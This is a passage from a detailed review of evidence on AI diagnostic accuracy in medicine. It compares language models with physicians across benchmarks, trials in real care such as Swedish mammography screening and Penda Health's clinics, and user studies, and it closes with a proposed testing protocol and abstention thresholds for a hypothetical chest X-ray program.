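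Accuracy still varied greatly by disease. All four systems correctly diagnosed at least 98% of appendicitis cases, but only 37% to 53% of pneumonia cases and 23% to 43% of bleeds around the brain. Only seven patients had such bleeds. When the team's system misdiagnosed an inflamed gallbladder, it usually recorded gallstones but left out the inflammation, the same mistake the medical model Meditron made in the study by Hager and colleagues.

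In an earlier study by Ferber and colleagues, four board-certified physicians worked up 290 admissions from the collection that supplied most of these cases, and diagnosed 77.6% correctly. Bao and colleagues reported 84.6% for their own system on the same mix of diseases. The margins of error overlap slightly, but current models are probably now as accurate as specialists on these records and may be more accurate. The physicians' 77.6% is also well below what the doctors scored in 2024 when they were given the information. The patients and diseases were different, but doctors, like models, may be less accurate when they have to gather the facts themselves.

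The probabilities the system gave at each step let readers follow its reasoning. One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, the system gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 89% and a clot in the lung 5%, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. A student would presumably notice this error. The probability of a clot rose to 45% after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 96% after a CT scan of the chest, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 29 for the chest scan. The final diagnosis was correct, and the score does not reflect the early error.

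Hospital records probably make the task easier than it is in practice. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that doctors write discharge summaries in hindsight and may leave out distracting observations, rival explanations and the doubts they had at the time, all of which a test of reasoning under uncertainty needs. Records also contain only the tests that a doctor chose to order, so if a model requests a chest scan and the record has one, that alone shows that a doctor thought the scan worthwhile.

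### Listing the possibilities early

Early in a case, a doctor draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* (2026) announced a study by Rao and colleagues that tested 21 models on 29 published cases. The models first received the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then examination findings and laboratory results. Every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, although each named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given the complete case.

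The 80% is the failure rate for lists of possible diagnoses written while the answer was still unknown, not a rate of misdiagnosis. Each model received more information at the next stage, even if its list had failed.

The announcement doesn't define failure, but the definition can be partly inferred from the study's overall scores. These combine four tasks (listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, making the final diagnosis and managing treatment) and penalise uneven performance. A model with 20% on the first task and 100% on the other three would average 80% before any penalty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both scored 78%, and they are unlikely to have been nearly perfect on the other three tasks. The overall score therefore probably gives partial credit for an incomplete list, while the failure rate counts any list that wasn't fully right.

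People would also find it hard to score well under such a strict count. Medical students graded the models' answers, but Mass General Brigham doesn't mention any students or doctors taking the test themselves. The study is good evidence that models do worse at the start of a case than at the end, but it can't show that a beginner would have written better lists.

### Emergencies that a chatbot sends home

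Recognising an emergency is the novice-level task where a wrong answer from partial information does the most damage. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2026 Nature Medicine study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It told some patients with impending respiratory failure, and some with diabetic ketoacidosis (dangerously acidic blood caused by a lack of insulin), to seek an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

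Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) replied that the test's format was to blame, not the model's ability, because people don't talk to a chatbot in the style of an exam. The objection is fair, and the 52% shouldn't be read as the share of emergencies that the service misses in daily use. But the real share isn't necessarily lower, because a worried person at home may leave out a symptom that an exam question would state. Only studies with lay users can show which effect is larger.

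In *ER-Reason*, the models tended to make the opposite mistake, treating patients as sicker than they were, which the paper calls overtriage. On a combined measure of their decisions, they did best on the sickest patients, with a top score of 87%, while no model got much beyond 50% on patients who were well enough to go home. The models had a doctor's notes on someone already in an emergency department, where it is sensible to assume the worst. Whether a model is too cautious or not cautious enough seems to depend on the setting and the wording. That is worrying, but it doesn't support a general claim that models overlook emergencies.

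### A model that outperformed physicians

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) published a much more favourable result in *Science*. Mehandru and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 beat physicians on diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, teaching cases, and vignettes about how to manage a patient. Bao and colleagues report that it also beat physicians at giving second opinions on 76 emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

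*ER-Reason* plays down the emergency result at one point by saying that the study used curated cases instead of real documentation. But it says elsewhere that physicians in the study scored lists of diagnoses for real emergency notes, so the result can't be dismissed as another exam score. The two physicians who scored the lists agreed exactly on only 54% of them, though random disagreement would tend to make a difference between the model and doctors harder to detect, not create one.

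Bao and colleagues describe a system that imitates a panel of physicians and chooses its own next question or test. It was more accurate than generalist physicians on both published cases and emergency records.

The study by Brodeur and colleagues used o1-preview, which was also one of the four models in the first script concordance study. It scored 58.5% there, below the senior residents. Brodeur and Buckley worked on both studies. Because the studies tested the same model and shared some researchers, neither the model's age nor the researchers' attitude to AI can explain why it did better than doctors in one and worse in the other.

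### Why the results point in opposite directions

Much of the explanation is probably that strong evidence hides earlier mistakes. Suppose a model assessing the earlier patient, who has a 20% chance of a clot, wrongly gives an irrelevant detail a ratio of 2. Its estimate rises to 33%. If a scan with a ratio of 50 then comes back positive, the model's estimate rises to 96%, compared with 93% for a doctor who ignored the detail. A study that marks only the final diagnosis would count both as correct, while a script concordance test would have caught the model's error when it happened. *ER-Reason* details a case in which GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the right diagnosis despite reasoning wrongly along the way.

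Such an error is harmless if every patient gets the scan anyway, but not if the model's early estimate determines who gets one.

The two kinds of test also have different standards for a correct answer. A final diagnosis is usually confirmed by a scan, an operation or the later course of the illness, whereas a script concordance answer is scored against a panel's opinion. A model that weighed a finding more accurately than the panel would therefore lose points. This could account for some of the models' low scores on ambiguous findings, but it does less to explain their low scores on irrelevant details, where a panel is unlikely to be wrong.

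Some results, such as those for differential diagnoses in the study by Rao and colleagues and for billing codes in *ER-Reason*, look bad mainly because no people took the same test for comparison. Where doctors have attempted the same cases as recent models, as in the work of Brodeur and Ferber and their colleagues, the models have usually done as well as the doctors or better. The script concordance studies are the important exception because they have by far the largest human baseline, and the models in them scored well below experienced doctors, though the best of those models, o3, dates from 2025.

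### What the newest models still miss

*InclusionMed* (2026), a November report by a group of the same name, covers 22 recent models on five benchmarks. Average scores ranged from 17.5 to 49.1 out of 100, with Gemini 4 Argon first and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind. The scoring is strict, so these results are not as poor as they look for models that compete with doctors elsewhere.

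One of the five, PhysicianBench, has models carry out a doctor's instructions inside a simulated record system. It has 100 cases with a total of 670 checkpoints, and a case counts as completed only if the model passes every checkpoint in it. The ten leading models failed 912 of their 6,700 checkpoints, or just under 14%, but completed only about half of the cases. The table shows where they failed.

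| Type of checkpoint | Number | Median failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving data | 103 | 4.9% |
| Clinical reasoning | 356 | 12.8% |
| Carrying out an action | 112 | 17.4% |
| Documentation | 99 | 14.6% |

Clinical reasoning accounts for 51% of the failures and 53% of the checkpoints, so the models failed at it slightly less often than they did overall. They were more likely to fail at entering the order or writing the note.

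Scores also depend on how answers are marked. Another benchmark, DxFiles, has 312 cases from the same journal series as the puzzles on which o1 beat physicians. An answer with the correct main diagnosis still fails if it adds any diagnosis that the case doesn't support. GPT-6 Astra led the reasoning category, which averages DxFiles with a second benchmark, at 58.7. *InclusionMed* gives no doctors' scores for either benchmark, so its results don't show how 58.7 compares with a physician's performance. GPT-6.1 Sol marked the DxFiles answers but was also one of the models tested, and it came second in the category, so the order at the top deserves some caution.

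The second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, bears most directly on missing information. Models reply to clinicians' questions, and physicians wrote the criteria for a good reply to each. Among the ten leading models, the median pass rate was 66.1% for criteria about gathering and clarifying information, compared with 72.4% for medical accuracy. Gathering information was the weakest of eight categories for seven of the ten models. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in this category (74.2%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored lowest (55.2%).

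The gap is moderate, and *InclusionMed* gives no pass rates for doctors to compare it with, although the AAMC expects every new doctor to seek out missing findings. Together with the retrieval figure from PhysicianBench, it suggests that current models rarely fail to retrieve a fact on file but are less dependable at noticing that the person asking has left something out. The two benchmarks are too different for an exact comparison, and neither tests the model with a patient. *InclusionMed* found no suitable benchmark for people who ask about their own health, and only 79 of the 388 benchmarks it considered involve more than one round of conversation.

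## Results when patients and clinicians use the systems

A benchmark gives a model a complete question and scores its answer. Patients at home have to decide what to type, the model may or may not ask for missing information, and the patients then have to interpret the reply. A model that would answer the complete question correctly can still fail to help a patient if any of these steps goes wrong.

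Let a be the share of conversations in which the model gives the right answer, k the share of those in which the user adopts it, and r the share of the other conversations in which the user finds the right answer anyway. Then

user's accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × r

Suppose a model is right in 90% of conversations, and its users adopt half of its right answers and find the right answer themselves in a fifth of the conversations where it is wrong. Their accuracy is (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.47, or 47%. The model's accuracy in conversations can also be well below its test score, because it depends on what the user typed.

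### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured these losses in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

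Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, some used Llama 3 and some used Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. The table shows, in percent, how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

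| Relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the scenario directly | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| User's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, though it still named one in at most a little under half of its answers. Chatbot users chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The model-only triage tests did not show whether ordinary users would get better advice than exam-style prompts produce. At least for these three models, the users ended up with worse answers.

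The table shows two losses of similar size. About a quarter of the right answers were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition. Then about half of the users whose chatbot did mention one left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, barely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so users' shorter lists explain part of the second loss.

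Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information needed for the diagnosis, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

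Neither of two tests without human participants would have predicted these results. In the first, the researchers scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. In the second, they replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they struggled with different scenarios.

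None of the participants was ill. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to do so.

### Whether a model that asks questions would help

The three models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether newer ones would do better with real users. A model that asks good questions should at least reduce the first loss, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Doctors interview patients for the same reason.

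Google's research system AMIE keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing facts, and uses them to choose its next question. Before giving its assessment, it repeats what it has understood so that the patient can correct it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE interviewed each patient by text up to five days before the visit. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%.

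This is good evidence that a model can get the facts it needs from real patients. The clinic's doctors produced lists of similar quality and plans that were better on practicality and cost. But they received AMIE's transcript and list before the visit, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done without them. The final diagnosis came from records that partly reflect those doctors' judgement, which could also favour AMIE.

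A supervising physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. With 100 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints, pregnant patients and people who could take part only by phone.

The Boston study can't show whether questions would fix the second loss, because the patients didn't have to decide anything alone. The supervisor corrected any errors with them afterwards, and they then saw a clinician. If better questions brought the models in Bean and colleagues' study back to 94.9% in conversations with users, but users still adopted only half of the right answers, the users would score about 47%, roughly the same as the people who had no chatbot. A newer model would also have to make its answer easier to act on, perhaps by giving one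 clear recommendation instead of several possibilities.

### Doctors who reject good advice and accept bad

Doctors know which facts matter, but they too can fail to use a model's correct answers. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists three studies that scored doctors working with and without a language model. The scores are in percent.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
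|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six vignettes, GPT-4 | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Managing a patient, five vignettes, GPT-4 | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 |
| Right diagnosis among ten, 302 published cases, PaLM 2 | 44.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |

In the first study, the doctors gained almost nothing from a model that scored 18 points higher than they did, so they must have missed or rejected much of what it got right. In the second study, the doctors nearly matched the model. The gap between doctors and model evidently depends on the task, and perhaps on how doctors use the model.

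The opposite mistake is to accept wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study that Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays and other scans, with suggestions from a language model. The team also rated how good the model's stated reasons were.

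Better reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). Greater expertise made them less likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 0.54). For a reader who would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions (odds of 2:3), multiplying the odds by 1.71 raises the share to 53%, and multiplying them by 0.54 lowers it to 26%.

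In one case, the lump in a woman's chest wall was a fibrous tumour of the lung's lining. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and gave an accurate-sounding description of the scan to support it. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers first misdiagnosed a lung infection, but all five gave the right diagnosis after reading the model's explanation.

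Whether persuasive explanations help therefore depends on how often the model is right. Song and colleagues used one set-up in which the model was right 76% of the time and another in which it was right 27% of the time. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose readers adopt 80% of right suggestions and still reach the right diagnosis in 60% of cases where the suggestion is wrong. Suppose also that more persuasive explanations change these rates to 90% and 50%. By the formula above, readers' accuracy would then rise from 75% to 80% with the better model but fall from 65% to 61% with the worse one.

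AuntMinnie attributes the difference between 27% and 76% to text descriptions that radiologists wrote for the second set-up. But that set-up also used GPT-5, while the first gave the images to the older GPT-4o, so the difference can't be attributed to the descriptions alone. Ten readers are also too few to establish how much expertise protects readers in general.

Expertise also affects what goes into the model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a study in which readers wrote down what they saw on brain scans and language models suggested diagnoses from those descriptions. Three models were right in 78.8% to 83.8% of cases when neuroradiologists wrote the descriptions. With radiology residents' descriptions, the lowest accuracy was about 71%. Beginners may need the advice most, but they give the model less useful descriptions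 and are worse at spotting its mistakes.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Good test results have carried over to care in some cases, with the strongest evidence in breast screening. In Sweden's standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one that used a commercial image classifier. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the classifier scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

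The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
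| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out an increase of 20% or more, as the trial was designed to do. The margin also includes no change and a modest increase, so the trial does not establish the 12% reduction presented in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. It does show that the new procedure missed no more cancers than the old one, to within the 20% limit. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and screening detected 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

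The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation because most of the extra cancers found with AI would not have surfaced within two years. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which, together with the sensitivities, implies that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, or by about 33 at the most favourable end of the margin of error. Finding the extra cancers early may well save lives, but some may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell these cases apart.

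A trial like this gives better evidence than a test on stored images. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations with three-dimensional mammography. The study estimated that a similar procedure could cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That figure assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans exactly as before, but they might read differently if they knew the software's score.

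### A second check in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and work largely without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o each time the officer finishes a section, such as the history or the prescription. It then shows green for no concern, yellow for advice that the officer can open, or red for a warning that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer makes every decision.

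*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work Penda put into fitting the tool to its clinics. The first design checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions gave too many red warnings about incomplete histories and called for tests the clinics didn't have. The team added Kenyan guidelines to the model's instructions and relaxed some thresholds, but missing vital signs could still trigger a red warning.

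Even then, officers ignored many red warnings in the first month. Penda responded with coaching, colleagues who promoted the tool, and reports that showed officers how they compared with their peers.

The study covered 39,849 visits, with half of the officers at each clinic randomly chosen to have the tool. Physicians who didn't know which officers had it rated a sample of 5,666 visits. They found that the group with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in relative terms. In absolute terms, this was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that the physicians found such errors in about a third of visits without the tool. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a larger benefit, with 22% fewer treatment errors. This difference is a reason for caution when using one language model to judge how much another helps.

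OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The blinding limits how much this could have influenced the ratings. The measure that came directly from patients showed no clear benefit. In a follow-up call, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

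*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool with 103 officers in 16 Penda clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, a missed diagnosis or an emergency referral.

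Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the result favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (margin of error 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the group without it. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear difference. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a small improvement.

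Documentation improved. A panel of Kenyan family physicians was more likely to find the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the officer had the tool. But patients' health did not measurably change, possibly because most of these patients would have recovered anyway or because the corrected errors were minor.

Officers also did not get the full benefit of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases. Rejecting good advice was the more common problem here, whereas the readers in Song and colleagues' study were sometimes too easily persuaded.

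Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which AI Consult seems to have helped. An officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest that suggested a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed it. She credited the tool with helping her and said that on another day she would have missed it. The program can't listen to a heart, so it could help only by prompting a person who could. One such case doesn't show how often this happens, and it would barely affect the results of a trial of about 9,700 patients.

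### AMIE and MIRA with simulated patients

The most impressive comparisons between doctors and conversational systems come from simulations. Trained actors played the patients for AMIE. MIRA, a system from Dresden and Heidelberg, worked through recorded emergency cases in a copy of a hospital record system, with a second language model playing the patient. MIRA could order tests and write prescriptions, choosing from over 85,000 options, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. The scores below, from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, are percentages.

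| System and cases | Measure | Doctors | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, 159 scenarios with actors | Right diagnosis ranked first | 66 | 78 |
| AMIE, actors plus skin photographs, heart tracings and documents | Right diagnosis in the top three | 68 | 80 |
| AMIE, 100 scenarios over several visits | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72 | 95 |
| MIRA, 311 recorded cases | Right diagnosis | 78.1 | 87.8 |

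The doctors in the AMIE studies had to type to their patients, which was unfamiliar and prevented physical exams. This probably lowered their scores. In the Boston clinic, where doctors saw their patients as usual, AMIE's lead disappeared and the doctors' plans were more practical than AMIE's.

MIRA's cases covered only eight diagnoses, and its simulated patient answered from hospital notes that a doctor had already organized. Bean and colleagues found that language models playing patients did far better with the same chatbots than people did, which is a reason to distrust simulated patients. An actor who has learned a script probably falls somewhere between the two. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence of how these systems handle clear answers than of how they would handle a confused patient in an emergency department.

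In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre describes both systems as research developments that are not in use at hospitals. MIRA's developers present it as support for medical staff, according to TU Dresden (2026).

### Features that the better results share

The systems with the best evidence from real care do narrow tasks. The mammography classifier scores one kind of image. AI Consult covers all of primary care but only checks what an officer has already written, and AMIE in Boston took histories but didn't treat anyone. The classifier and AI Consult also take their input from work that staff already do, so nobody has to decide what to tell the software. This removes much of the first loss in Bean and colleagues' study, although AI Consult still misses any symptom that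 the officer didn't record.

Local adjustment made a visible difference at Penda, where the same model was a nuisance or useful depending on its thresholds. The Thai eye-screening program also had an accurate model, but poor lighting and slow connections hampered its use. Swedish mammography was probably an easier setting because trained staff take standardised images and the program already had a fixed procedure for reading them.

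A person had a defined role in each system, but this protects patients only if people can perform that role well. Song and colleagues found that asking a doctor to judge a persuasive explanation is risky. Radiologists had a simpler task in MASAI. A mammogram with a score of 10 automatically went to a second radiologist, so nobody had to be persuaded that it needed another reading, and a radiologist still read every mammogram with a lower score.

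MASAI and the Penda trial also tracked what happened to patients afterwards. Those outcomes made AI Consult look less clearly successful than it would have if the researchers had only counted errors in the notes. The Boston study had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE affected patient outcomes.

No trial has varied these features one at a time, so it is plausible that they contribute, but the evidence is only a few cases. Penda's first study comes closest, because the tool had more effect after the coaching began. But by then the officers had also had a month of practice, and Penda had made the software faster.

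## Laboratory tests that reveal these weaknesses before deployment

A trial on patients can take years, and faults in the program can harm them. Developers can find many faults earlier by running the program on stored cases, changing one thing at a time and checking whether the answer changes when it should. Each of the seven tests below checks for a weakness that researchers have already looked for in real systems.

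| Test | What changes | What a sound model does | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove a needed input | The image or a key result is missing, without warning | Reports the gap and declines to answer | Clues in the text, or invented findings |
| 2. Change an irrelevant detail | A side marker, the order of options, an unrelated remark | Keeps its answer | Reliance on a shortcut or on wording |
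| 3. Change a decisive detail | The finding itself, and as little else as possible | Changes its answer | Answers based on context or habit |
| 4. Split the results | Nothing; testers score each treatment status, device and patient group separately | Does well in every group | A weak group behind a good average |
| 5. Go to outside hospitals | Patients, equipment and practice | Stays accurate and calibrated | Dependence on conditions at the home hospital |
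| 6. Feed in extreme cases | Dangerous or impossible values, unusable images | Recognises the emergency and questions the impossible | Too few extremes in the training data |
| 7. Test students and trainees | The test-taker | Does at least as well as beginners | Failure at a novice-level task, or an unfair test item |

The order runs roughly from cheap to expensive, so it costs little to reject a program that fails early.

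### A chest X-ray product in all seven tests

A hypothetical program uses a chest X-ray and the doctor's referral note to judge whether a patient has a collapsed lung. It can also pass the case to a radiologist. In the company's own test of 1,000 patients, it found 180 of 200 collapsed lungs (90%) and cleared 760 of the 800 patients without one (95%). All figures for this product are invented.

The testers first send the program only the notes, without the X-rays. They use the 200 patients with a collapsed lung and 200 of the others, so guessing would score about 50%. A sound program would report that the image is missing in all 400 cases. This one answers every time and gets 280 right (70%), far more than guessing would be expected to produce. It does so because many of the notes include the request "check drain position", which reveals that the patient is being treated for a collapsed lung.

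The groups have to be equal because a program that always answered "no" would score 80% on the company's original 1,000 patients. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example, in which every finding was present in one part of the question set. Always answering "yes" scored 100% there, and a medical model that received only the text scored 91.8%. If a program explains its answers, testers can also count the claims in its reasoning that remain when the image is removed, as Zafar and colleagues do.

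For the second test, the testers put the image back and replace the side marker with one from another hospital. Some answers change between runs even when the input is the same, so the testers also run the unchanged cases twice, and 8 of 400 answers differ (2%). With the new marker, 36 differ (9%), so the marker probably accounts for about 7 of those 9 percentage points.

Testers can mistake random variation for an effect. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft study that removed and swapped images, also shuffled the answer options while leaving the images in place. GPT-5 then answered about eight more of the 175 questions correctly, which may be chance.

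The third test works best with pairs of X-rays, each pair from one patient. The first X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and the second, taken a few days later, shows the lung expanded with the drain still in. A program that reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects a drain could be right about half of these images, but it would never get both images in a pair right. The testers therefore count a pair as correct only if both answers are right, and the program being tested gets 40 of 100 pairs.

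Real pairs are scarce, so researchers also edit images. *RoentMod* adds artificial disease to real X-rays while keeping the patient's other features. Many publicly available models used other diseases as shortcuts for detecting the one in question. In the imagined product, adding fluid around the lung would raise the score for a collapsed lung.

Editing software can introduce errors. Software trained on hospital X-rays may erase the chest drain along with the collapsed lung, since the two usually occur together. *RadEdit* (2023) uses masks to limit which regions can change. The model being tested might also respond to traces of the editing instead of the missing disease. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) checks for this by editing a different part of the image and counting how often the model reports no lesion when one is still there.

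In the fourth test, the testers ask a radiologist to record which of the 200 patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. The program found 148 of the 150 with a drain (99%) but only 32 of the 50 without one (64%). The margin of error for the second figure runs from roughly 50% to 76%, which is still far below the first. The testers then compare results by type of X-ray machine (portable or fixed), age and sex. They have to be careful with small differences, because among 20 groups that don't really differ, about one will appear to differ at the usual 5% level.

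The results of the fourth test largely predict those of the fifth. At one outside hospital, 70% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, so the program should find (0.7 × 99%) + (0.3 × 64%), or about 88% of them. At a second hospital, which sends X-rays mainly from its emergency department, only 20% have a drain, so the program should find 71%. A company that tested only at the first hospital would report a successful external validation.

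For the sixth test, the testers collect 50 X-rays of an emergency in which a collapsed lung has pushed the heart aside, and add some blank and upside-down images. The program recognises all 50 emergencies. If the testers had to construct such cases, as Pias and colleagues did with their artificially critical patients, a doctor would need to check that each one was physically possible.

Finally, 20 final-year medical students and ten radiology trainees read the 50 X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain. The students find 29 on average and the trainees 41, compared with 32 for the program. The program does slightly better than the average student, but the 18 collapsed lungs it misses include six that at least 19 of the 20 students find. Those six cases are good evidence that the program fails at something a beginner can do, which the averages alone would not show.

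The students should also take the altered cases from the earlier tests, because altering a case can make it harder for anyone, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge of their swapped images. If the program's accuracy falls by 25 points on altered cases and the students' falls by 10, only the 15-point difference counts against the program.

### How much a perfect result proves

The program recognised all 50 emergencies, but it could still miss some in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

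(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 50 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. A company that wants to claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure in n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

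The bound holds only for independent cases drawn at random from the patients in question. Fifty X-rays of five patients give the testers little more information than one X-ray of each patient would. The bound also covers only the kind of case tested, so a perfect result on obvious emergencies gives no information about small collapses.

### When a program should decline to answer

A program that can pass cases to a radiologist needs a rule for when to do so. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points, and declining scores zero. If the program has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when

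p > k / (1 + k)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, as in the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, k is 1 and the program should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold is 90%.

The imagined product made 60 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Suppose it reported 99% confidence on 800 cases and got 8 of them wrong, and reported 74% confidence on the other 200 and got 52 wrong. With k = 9, it scores 792 − 72 = 720 points on the first group and 148 − 468 = −320 on the second. The product would score 400 by answering every case and 720 by handing over the 200 lower-confidence cases.

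This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. Freyer and colleagues found that two decision models were both about 98% confident in their surest answers. With k = 9, the model that was right on 98.3% of those answers would gain 0.83 points per answer. The other model was overconfident. It was right on only 89.2% and would lose 0.08 points per answer, so it would score higher by declining all of those questions.

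Declining also creates work for a radiologist, who must then read the X-ray. If the test deducts c points for each declined case, the threshold falls to (k − c)/(1 + k), or 80% when k is 9 and c is 1. Because a program could avoid all mistakes by declining every case, testers should report the share of cases it declines along with its accuracy.

### Private test sets

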